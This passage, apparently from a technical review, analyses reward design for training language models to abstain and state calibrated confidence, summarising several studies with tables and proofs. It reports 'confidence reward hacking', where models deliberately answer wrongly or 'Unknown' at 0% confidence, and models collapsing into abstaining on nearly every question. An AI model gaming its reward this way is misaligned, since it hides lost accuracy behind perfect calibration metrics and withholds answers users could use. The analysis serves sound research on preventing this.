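| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance. However, their main measure is correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the L = 1 score, and a reward of 0 trains for L = 1. At L = 3, the model with a threshold of 0.75 does best. The experiment shows that models learn roughly the trade-off they are trained on, but it gives no reason to prefer one trade-off to another.

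Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty more widely. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty (L = 0), the model got about 15% of the test puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, although the prompt didn't label puzzles as easy or hard.

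They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset, using a separate copy of the model for each penalty. The results below are averages over 16 responses to each of 2,538 problems.

| Penalty L | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
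| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The first step, from L = 0 to L = 1, removes almost half of the errors and lowers accuracy by less than one point. The last step, from L = 5 to L = 10, lowers accuracy by 19 points and errors by only 2.5 points. That is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but not if it is five times as bad.

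These figures may be a little optimistic, because they come from the same problems that the researchers used to choose which version of each model to keep. The results also match the theory only in part. When the researchers scored all five models with each of the five penalties, the model trained with the matching penalty scored highest for three of them. For the other two, a model trained with a neighbouring penalty scored slightly higher.

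### Abstaining too much

A model that abstains on every question never makes an error, and training can get stuck at this behavior. GRPO provides no training signal on a question if every response to it is an abstention, so it can't reinforce answering even when the model could have answered.

When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with L = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% at around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. The model's few remaining attempts at easy puzzles evidently succeeded often enough for training to reinforce answering. With L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

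That collapse was a training failure, because a better policy than always abstaining existed even under the harsh penalty. The model trained with L = 10 averaged 0.559 when scored with L = 20, while always abstaining earns 0. The likely cause is that the model was much worse at the start than it could become. Before training, about 90% of its responses to hard puzzles and 25% of those to easy ones ran past the 4,096-token limit. An unfinished or badly formatted response lost half of L, which is 10 points when L = 20. Abstaining was therefore far better until the model learned to finish its reasoning, and by then it might have stopped attempting the puzzles. For the MATH experiments, the researchers began with 20 training steps without a penalty for wrong answers, to teach the model the answer format.

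A strict grader can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, Llama came to abstain on about 96% of the CRAG questions. A rule that looks for particular wording rejects correct answers that are phrased differently. Since p is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, p falls below the threshold for many correct answers, and abstaining then has the higher expected reward.

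Labelling questions as unanswerable in advance does not reliably solve this problem. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. When they used these labels for R-Tuning, which teaches a model to imitate "I don't know" on such questions, Llama abstained on 91% of grade-school mathematics problems, although it had solved 83% of them before training. With the three-valued reward, it answered 84.6% correctly and abstained on 2.7%. Adding the labels to that reward, so that abstaining earned 1 on the marked questions, lowered the L = 1 score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. The researchers suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

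It is harder to tell whether a model abstains too much at a high threshold, because a model then earns more reward by withholding some answers that would usually be right. The L = 10 model in the MATH table abstained on 34.4% of its attempts. The L = 0 model was right 88.5% of the time overall, so it must have been right at least two times in three on the problems where the L = 10 model abstained. But the threshold at L = 10 is 0.91, so a success probability of two in three, or even 85%, is too low to justify an answer.

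### Who sets the threshold

The right threshold depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating a lift's capacity limit does more harm than making up an acronym's expansion or making a small mistake while helping a student study. OpenAI's guidelines for its models' behaviour only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any L above 0. Mohamadi and colleagues recommend choosing L by experiment, comparing error and abstention rates on held-out questions.

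A developer who trains a model for the general public has to choose one threshold for people with very different needs. The natural solution is to train a single model to adjust to a threshold given in the prompt. Two groups tried this, and neither got it to work well.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to t / (1 − t). The model's abstention rate barely depended on t, and it abstained too often even when t was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success by drawing L from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Their model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but the rate increased by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty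 to the highest, compared with 34 points across the five separately trained models.

Mohamadi and colleagues' explanation is that learning one policy for the average penalty is easier than learning a different policy for each value. A model that ignores the stated penalty is in effect trained on the average, which is 3.6 in their case, and a model they trained with L fixed at 3.6 did slightly better than the adjustable one. The same argument may explain why the other group's model abstained so often. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of t / (1 − t) is infinite, because values of t near 1 give enormous penalties. A model that ignores t and is sometimes wrong would then score best by always abstaining. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which probably kept the model from doing so.

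Wu and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the decision to withhold an answer to the user's software. They trained the model to state a confidence q with every answer, and the software withholds the answer if q is below the user's chosen threshold t. Their goal, which they call behavioural calibration, is that for any t, at least a fraction t of the answers shown should be correct. Their reward averages the three-valued reward over all thresholds, which makes it a proper scoring rule.

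On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, up from 0.72 before training. Its accuracy was 39.5%, slightly above the 36.1% of a copy trained with a binary reward. GPT-5 was far more accurate, at 68%, but had an AUROC of only 0.71.

Their main measure compares the ratio of correct to wrong answers, taken over all thresholds, with the same ratio when the model answers everything. An answer with confidence q passes a fraction q of the thresholds, so dividing the first ratio by the second gives the average confidence of correct answers divided by that of wrong ones. The published scores imply a result of about 2.2 for the small trained model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the researchers trained it to state confidence on mathematics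 problems but only prompted GPT-5 to do so.

Some of the skill carried over to SimpleQA, on which the model had no training. The model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although it answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration there as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Their figures support the comparison with Gemini better than the one with Grok. On a smoothed version of ECE, where lower is better, the model scored 0.46, Gemini 0.45 and Grok 0.31.

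### How little an abstention reveals

Even a model with a well-chosen threshold gives its user very little information. If a model trained with L = 1 answers a question, the user can infer at most that p is probably above 0.5. An answer with a 55% chance of being right looks the same as one with a 99% chance. If the model abstains, the user gets no answer, even if they would have welcomed a guess with a 40% chance of being right because they could easily check it.

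An abstention earns 0 whether the withheld answer would have been right or wrong, so the algorithm learns about p only from attempts in which the model answers.

Using several models with different thresholds can recover some of what is lost. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to their L = 10 model first, passed it to the L = 5 model if the first one abstained, and continued down to L = 1. Which model answers is a rough indication of how safe the answer is. This chain got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, using about 1.5 queries per problem on average. The L = 0 model alone got the same share right but 11.4% wrong. The L = 1 model alone achieved most of that improvement with one query per problem, getting 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong.

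Withholding a long answer can also withhold many sound steps. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to give a confidence for each step of a written solution, so that software could highlight only the doubtful steps. They had grades only for final answers, so they treated the lowest step confidence as the confidence of the whole solution. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, training raised the AUROC of the step confidences from 0.62 to 0.79.

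A stated confidence is more useful than a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer only if it is accurate near the user's threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their specialist MATH models with a model trained by Damani and colleagues' method, which bases the reward on both correctness and stated confidence. They let that model answer only when its confidence reached the threshold for each penalty, L. With perfectly calibrated confidence and equally good answers, it should have done as well as the specialists. It came close at L = 1, with 87.3% correct and 7.4% wrong. At L = 10 it got only 42.7% right, against 62.9% for the specialist, with about the same share of errors.

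Part of the problem was that the model used the confidence scale unevenly. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 barely changed its results, so it must rarely have stated a confidence between those values. It also gave many of its correct answers a confidence below the 0.91 needed at L = 10. The specialists avoided this problem because their training rewarded the decision itself, but the researchers had to train a new model for each penalty.

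## Rewarding the answer and its confidence together

Rewarding a model with only the Brier score encourages honest confidence but gives the model no reason to choose a good answer. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model reports p, the probability that the answer is correct. That expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.5 and rises to zero, the best possible score, at both p = 1 and p = 0. A model can seldom be certain that its answer is right, but it can always get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong, such as "unknown" or nonsense, and stating a confidence of 0%.

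*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for cases where a model deliberately answers wrongly because it is rewarded for accurately reporting low confidence. This includes abstaining if the grader counts abstentions as wrong.

A model trained with GRPO would quickly learn this exploit. Suppose it writes eight responses to a question that it gets right half the time when it tries. Six are real attempts with 50% confidence, and two are "unknown" with 0% confidence. Each attempt earns −0.25 whether it is right or wrong, and each "unknown" earns 0. The average reward is −0.1875, so each "unknown" has an advantage of +0.1875 and each attempt, even a correct one, has an advantage of −0.0625.

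Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly after earlier training with a binary reward. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0, so calibration metrics alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' solution, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the binary correctness reward to the Brier reward:

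RLCR reward = a − (q − a)²

As before, a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², which lies between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns −q², which lies between −1 and 0. For an answer with success probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last expression proves both parts of Damani and colleagues' theorem. For any answer, the term (q − p)² lowers the expected reward unless q = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. No choice of confidence can give a less likely answer a higher expected reward.

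In the table below, the honest value of a reward is its expected value when the model states q = p. A model that gives up and states a confidence of 0% earns 0 under every reward in the table.

| Success probability p | Brier reward alone | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus the log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
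| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Suppose three of the six attempts in the group of eight responses are correct. Under RLCR, the correct attempts earn 0.75 each, the three wrong ones earn −0.25 each, and the two responses that gave up earn 0, for an average of 0.1875. GRPO now reinforces the correct attempts (+0.5625) and discourages both the wrong attempts (−0.4375) and giving up (−0.1875).

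RLCR rewards progress on hard questions less than the binary reward does. If a model improves its success probability from 0.05 to 0.10, its expected binary reward rises by 0.05, but its expected RLCR reward rises by only 0.0075, assuming its stated confidence matches its success probability. RLCR rewards progress on easy questions more. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the expected reward by 0.05 under the binary reward and by 0.0925 under RLCR. This happens because, at a stated confidence of q, the RLCR reward for a correct answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, so a model that states 5% confidence gains only 0.1 by being right.

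The theorem also describes the best policy but not how training reaches it. The expected reward, 2pq − q², is negative whenever the stated confidence q is more than twice the chance p of being right. A model that states 95% for answers with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.33 on average, so it would do better by giving up. Keeping the answer and stating 30% would be better still, earning 0.09, but training has to find that option before the model learns to give up.

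### How much weight the confidence can carry

A developer who cares a lot about calibration may want to give the Brier score more weight. If the weight is k, the honest value becomes

p − kp(1 − p) = p[1 − k(1 − p)].

With k = 2, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for giving up. It therefore has a reason to deliberately answer wrongly on hard questions, but not on easy ones.

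For any weight k above 1, giving up earns a higher expected reward when p is below 1 − 1/k. An error penalty of L = k − 1 sets the same confidence threshold, so doubling the Brier score makes a model give up on the same questions as a penalty of 1 per error. In this sense, the exploit is a form of unintended abstention. It may be harder to recognize, because the model can write a false answer with 0% confidence instead of "I don't know".

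Tan and colleagues point out that a developer may not notice the problem, because a model may fail only on the hard questions while overall accuracy rises. They also suggest using the effect deliberately when speculation would do harm, and explain how to subtract constants from a safe reward so that its honest value falls until the success probability reaches a chosen point and rises after it. However, this turning point differs from the abstention threshold. For the doubled Brier score, the honest value is lowest, at −0.125, when p = 0.25 and stays below 0 until p = 0.5. Between these two probabilities, a slightly better answer earns slightly more, but giving up altogether earns more than either answer. A developer who wanted a threshold of 0.25 would need a weight of 4/3.

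The log score causes more trouble. With a weight of 1, the honest value is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.648. A smaller weight narrows this range but never removes it. The reason is the penalty for being right after stating a very low confidence. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 1% has a log score of ln 0.01, or −4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. However large the reward for correctness, a low enough confidence turns a correct answer into a worse outcome than a wrong one.

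Damani and colleagues express the requirement as an inequality. Let S(q, a) be the score as a loss, and λ the reward for a correct answer. The honest value never falls as p rises if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the left-hand side is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is ln[(1 − p)/p], which has no upper limit.

Clipping the confidence to between a small value ε and 1 − ε makes the log score safe if its weight is also small enough. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model states a whole number from 0 to 100, which they convert to a confidence between 1/202 and 201/202. The log score can then vary by at most ln 201, or about 5.3. At a weight of 1, the reward for a correct answer would have to be at least 5.3 instead of 1. The developer can also keep the correctness reward at 1 and reduce the weight to 1/ln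 202, or about 0.19, as Tan and colleagues did in one of their tests. Clipping alone would not have been enough, because at a weight of 1 the model would still have an incentive to give up at confidences far above the minimum.

### The general conditions

Tan and colleagues treat the reward as two functions of the stated confidence: f(q) for a correct answer and g(q) for a wrong one. They look for pairs that make honest confidence optimal and never pay less for a better answer. They prove that smooth functions achieve this exactly when they meet two requirements, which in slightly different notation from theirs are

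f′(q) = w(q) and g′(q) = −w(q) · q/(1 − q), for some function w(q) that is never negative;
f(0) ≥ g(0), where both are the values approached as q goes to 0.

The condition on the slopes takes care of honesty. Raising the stated confidence slightly adds something to the reward for a correct answer and takes q/(1 − q) times as much from the reward for a wrong one. At q = 0.8, for example, the loss is four times the gain, so the increase breaks even for an answer that is right four times as often as it is wrong. In symbols, the expected reward changes with q at the rate

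p · w(q) − (1 − p) · w(q) · q/(1 − q) = w(q)(p − q)/(1 − q).

When w(q) is above zero, this is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is q = p.

The condition at q = 0 takes care of the answer. Since f never falls and g never rises as q increases, a correct answer that earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence also does so at every higher confidence. If the model improves its answer slightly, its honest value changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), which then cannot be negative. (The model would also adjust its confidence, but near the best report a small adjustment makes almost no difference.)

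This gives a test for any proper reward: when the stated confidence is almost zero, a correct answer should earn at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier reward alone fails, because the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. With correctness minus k times the Brier score, they earn 1 − k and 0, so k can be at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest Brier weight that passes. The binary reward also passes, with 1 against 0, but its w(q) is zero everywhere, so it gives no incentive to report confidence honestly.

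Tan and colleagues present their result as a generalization of Damani and colleagues' theorem, but it adds less generality than that suggests. It allows the extra reward for being right to depend on the stated confidence. However, adding a constant to f does not change which confidence is best, so any proper pair f and g can also be written as a fixed correctness reward plus a proper scoring rule, and the two papers then give the same condition. Tan and colleagues do add a simpler test at zero confidence and a method for building safe rewards.

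Their conditions also allow a safe reward to penalize wrong answers without limit as confidence approaches 100%, since this gives the model no reason to answer wrongly. But the penalty for correct answers must stay bounded as confidence approaches 0%, because an unlimited one would give the model a reason to answer wrongly.

### Building the reward from thresholds

The recipe comes from the abstention rewards of the previous section. Imagine a quiz with a confidence threshold t, in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Instead of deciding whether to answer, the model states a confidence q, and a program enters its answer in the quiz only if q is above t. If the program does this for every threshold between 0 and 1, and gives each quiz a weight w(t), the total rewards are

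correct: f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt
wrong: g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals become

correct: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²
wrong: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²,

which are exactly the RLCR rewards.

This explains why stating confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward. Answering a single quiz earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, or 2(p − t) after weighting, so the model should enter every quiz with a threshold below p and no others, which it does by stating q = p. If p is 0.7 and the model states 0.9, it also enters the quizzes with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where it loses on average. Those losses add up to 0.2² = 0.04, the same as the Brier penalty. If it states 0.5, it misses quizzes that would have earned it a total of 0.04. Answering wrongly on purpose can't help either, because a lower p reduces the expected reward from every quiz the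 model enters, and a quiz it skips earns nothing.

Wu and colleagues arrived at RLCR in a slightly different way. They first rescaled the rewards in each quiz to 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, then took a plain average over all thresholds. The rescaling multiplies the original rewards by 2(1 − t) and adds 2t − 1. Because the added term averages to zero, the plain average equals an average of the original rewards weighted by 2(1 − t).

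Other weights give other rewards.

| Weight on threshold t | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Honest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, plus a fixed 1 for a correct answer | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2(1 − t) | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p² |
| 1 | q | q + ln(1 − q) | p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |

The equal weighting in the last row gives a safe reward with no lower bound. Tan and colleagues also use the weights to arrange safe rewards by whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more.

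A weight of 1/t produces the log score, and it shows the problem with low confidence from another angle. The integral of 1/t from 0 is infinite, because the quizzes with thresholds near zero carry unlimited weight. Wu and colleagues leave out thresholds below ε and above 1 − ε, and scale the result so that the highest reward is 1 and the lowest is −1. For confidences within this range, a correct answer earns

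ln(q/ε) / ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

and a wrong one earns

ln[(1 − q)/(1 − ε)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

Both are zero at q = ε, so this version of the log score is safe.

Tan and colleagues prove that the construction covers every safe reward with smooth f and g. Each such reward is a weighted average of threshold quizzes, plus one constant for correct answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones. Much of the mathematics predates their paper, and they trace the formulas for f and g to a 1966 article on testing students, in which Shuford, Albert and Massengill also proposed a truncated log score.

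### Does the exploit appear in training?

Damani and colleagues designed a small task to provoke a model into giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The model sees up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and must predict the next draw. It may also answer −1, which is never correct, with a confidence of 0. After training on 10,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the RLCR reward was right 34.4% of the time. An identical model trained with correctness plus the log score answered −1 almost every time and had an accuracy of zero.

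They found no sign of the exploit when they used the same log reward on HotpotQA. The resulting model answered 59.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But their main HotpotQA test was not well suited to detecting selective failure. The model trained on a modified dataset that often left out one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, while the test questions included both, so the model had the least reason to give up on them. Accuracy did not collapse on six other datasets either, so the model probably did not learn to give up in general.

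Tan and colleagues looked for the exploit more systematically in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. They trained separate copies with different rewards on two collections of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), on HotpotQA, and on their own version of HotpotQA-Modified. In that version, easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither, so the model has to answer the hard ones from memory. Each copy trained for 500 steps and then answered every test question 16 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

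| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
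| Correctness plus 0.19 × log | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| RLCR | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 |

Rewarding confidence alone destroyed accuracy on every dataset. With the doubled Brier score, the damage ranged from almost none on BigMath and HotpotQA to a complete collapse on DeepMath, where the model failed on easy problems as well as hard ones. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model gave 16% fewer correct answers than with the binary reward on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. In percentage points, accuracy fell most on the medium questions. The log score with a weight of 1 did more damage than the doubled Brier score, as expected from its higher cutoff (0.648 instead of 0.5), while the smaller log weight and RLCR did little or no damage. By the end of training with an unsafe reward, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence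 of 0.

The cutoff for a single question does not explain the whole pattern. On hard BigMath problems, the model trained with the binary reward is right only 32% of the time, well below the cutoff of 0.5, yet doubling the Brier score lowered accuracy there by less than half a point. Tan and colleagues leave open when the exploit appears. One explanation that fits their figures is that a model can give up selectively only if it can tell which questions are hard. Otherwise, its choice to answer or give up depends on its average accuracy over the whole dataset. With the binary reward, this average was roughly two in three on BigMath and HotpotQA, high enough to make answering everything worthwhile, but only about 45% on DeepMath, where giving up on everything was better. In HotpotQA-Modified, the missing paragraphs are a visible sign of difficulty, and the model did give up selectively. Nobody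 has tested this explanation, and one reason to doubt it is that a model can usually tell at least some hard mathematics problems from easy ones.

A safe reward can still produce poor accuracy. The reward that weights all thresholds equally meets Tan and colleagues' conditions, but on DeepMath it produced accuracies of 33%, 23% and 29% on easy, medium and hard problems, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for the binary reward. The model had no incentive to answer wrongly, so the training process is probably the cause. At low confidence, this reward gives only about half as much as RLCR for being right, which may leave a model that is often wrong with less incentive to improve.

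Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B on HotpotQA-Modified. They report that the results largely agree with the theory, but formatting and training problems make these runs harder to interpret. Qwen 3 often failed to follow the required output format on DeepMath, which lowered its measured accuracy. Gemma's training was so unstable that the researchers switched to another algorithm, DAPO, and added a reward of 5 for correct formatting, five times the highest reward for a correct answer. All three models are small, and Damani and colleagues suspect that whether the exploit appears depends on model size as well as the data.

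The theory covers only single answers that are either right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit and probabilities spread over several possible answers to future work, and warn that grading errors can distort the confidence a model learns. They also don't settle what a model should do when a question lacks necessary information. If a user asks for a dog's drug dose without giving its weight, the model could guess a figure and state a confidence near 0%, or reply "not enough information" with a confidence of 100%. Under RLCR, the guess gets a reward near 0, while the second response gets 1 if the grader accepts it as correct and −1 if it does not. The developer therefore has to decide before training which response the grader should accept.

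## Setting up the training run

To train a model with RLCR or another safe reward, a developer must decide how the model states its confidence, which parts of a response each reward affects, how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, and how to grade the answers. These rewards make honest confidence the best policy, but a poor choice in any of these decisions can undermine that incentive, even if the scoring rule is strictly proper.

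### How the model states its confidence

Most methods have the model write its answer before its confidence, so that the confidence describes a specific answer that the model can examine. If the confidence came first, it might influence the answer.

The simplest format for confidence is a number written as text, such as "70%". The model samples this number like any other token, which adds noise. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise worsens the expected Brier score by exactly the variance of the number. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, and the model writes 50% half the time and 90% the other half. Its average confidence is right, but its expected Brier score is 0.04 worse than if it always wrote 70%.

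Sampling also limits what the model can learn, because GRPO can only reinforce responses the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about confidence. If a model writes 90% or 95% in almost every response, training can shift it from one to the other, but will rarely reveal that 40% would have scored better.

Fan and colleagues found that written confidences clustered on a few values, both before and after training. With a model they trained using RLCR, a user could choose among only about 15 distinct confidence thresholds in mathematics and 12 in programming. This may be why the RLCR model in Mohamadi and colleagues' test did so poorly at high thresholds.

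Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling during training. The model first answers a question. A program then reads the probability that the model gives to each of the 101 numbers it could write next, from 0 to 100. If wᵢ is the probability of writing i, the training loss is

loss = Σ wᵢ (i/100 − a)².

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its confidence many times. Training lowers this average directly, so every number contributes at each step, including those the model would almost never write. The loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the success probability, which is 67 if p is 0.667. The model therefore shouldn't keep probability spread over several numbers to express further uncertainty. After training, the user still sees an ordinary percentage.

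Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and measured ECE on five question sets. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, reads the model's confidence from token probabilities instead of a written number. They reserve two otherwise unused tokens and take the model's relative probability for the first one as its confidence. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the confidence is 0.06/0.08, or 75%. This allows 372 distinct thresholds in mathematics and 932 in programming. The drawback is that software has to extract the confidence and display it.

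To see how much of the benefit came from avoiding sampling, Fan and colleagues took models that other methods had trained to write numbers and replaced each sampled number with the average over the numbers the model might have written. On mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 for the RLCR model and from 0.78 to 0.86 for a model trained with binary rewards. Sampling had therefore discarded some useful information. But the RLCR model's ECE stayed at about 0.16, so the finer scale did not correct its miscalibration.

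For questions that call for more than one answer, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to give three answers with a confidence for each. In one medical example, the response was tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. Each Brier score therefore has a weight of one third against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, well within the limit of 1 from the previous section. When only one answer can be right, the reward also requires the confidences to add up to at most 100%, which honest confidences always do.

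On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the three answers included the right one 27% of the time, compared with 22% for three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The three answers also used about a third as many tokens. But on medical diagnosis, the first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model, so the ordinary model would have been better for a user who wanted a single diagnosis.

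A developer may want an agent to report a confidence at each step of a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) scores each of these confidences against the final outcome of the attempt, so the confidence at step 3 forecasts whether the whole attempt will succeed, not whether step 3 is right. The method can also include a term that keeps confidences away from 0% and 100%. Like any extra reward that depends on q, this term can move the best report away from p.

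### Training the confidence alone

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together, while *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the confidence. In each round, the model answers a question, and the program treats that answer as part of the prompt. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the program rewards only this number. The model therefore gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly, and the developer can use the log score at full weight without a separate reward for correctness.

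Llama 3 8B was trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. The reward was the log score, clipped to avoid taking the logarithm of zero and rescaled to range from −1 to 1. A run took seven days on one graphics processor.

Under the Brier score, rounding to the 11-point scale would reduce the expected reward only slightly, by at most 0.0025 per answer, because the nearest available number is never more than 0.05 from the success probability.

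A response also needs a reward when the program cannot read a confidence from it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues gave such responses −3, below any valid score, because a model could otherwise escape bad scores by breaking the format. Turtel and colleagues followed the same principle in their forecasting experiments, giving unreadable forecasts −1 under the Brier reward and −8 under the log reward, whose worst valid value after clipping was −6.9.

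Before training, Llama answered 63% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, but its stated confidence was poor, with an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586. Sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree achieved an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821. This method needs no training but requires extra answers to every question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their training substantially improved calibration and that the improvement carried over to new kinds of question without further training.

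Rewarding only the confidence can still change the answers, because the same parameters produce both. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they replaced the model's current responses with ones the current version had not written. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 56.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' design avoids this particular problem by having the current model write new answers in each round.

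Training only the confidence may also miss an improvement in the answers. In CREDO, the model writes its answer, then a short analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence. When Fan and colleagues removed this analysis, accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.3% to 70.9%, while calibration hardly changed. They suggest that learning to reason about confidence also improves the answers. However, they trained each version only once.

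### How dividing by the spread creates overconfidence

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives each question a similar influence on training. But this division can also make a strictly proper score encourage overconfidence.

Suppose a forecasting question has a 0.7 chance of resolving to yes. The model writes eight forecasts, four of 70% and four of 90%. The Brier reward scores all eight against the same outcome.

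If the outcome is yes, the 70% forecasts receive a reward of −0.09 and the 90% forecasts receive −0.01. The average is −0.05, so the 90% forecasts have an advantage of +0.04. If the outcome is no, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81 and the average is −0.65, so the 90% forecasts have an advantage of −0.16. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.04 when the outcome is yes and 0.16 when it is no.

| Outcome | Probability | Advantage of 90% without division | Advantage of 90% with division |
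|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | +0.04 | +1 |
| No | 0.3 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.02 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the overconfident forecast loses on average, as it should under a proper rule. A yes is more likely, but the loss from a no is four times the gain from a yes. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, so only their frequency matters, and training reinforces the 90% forecast.

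Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived a general version of this argument. In a large group, the expected advantage of a forecast q is approximately

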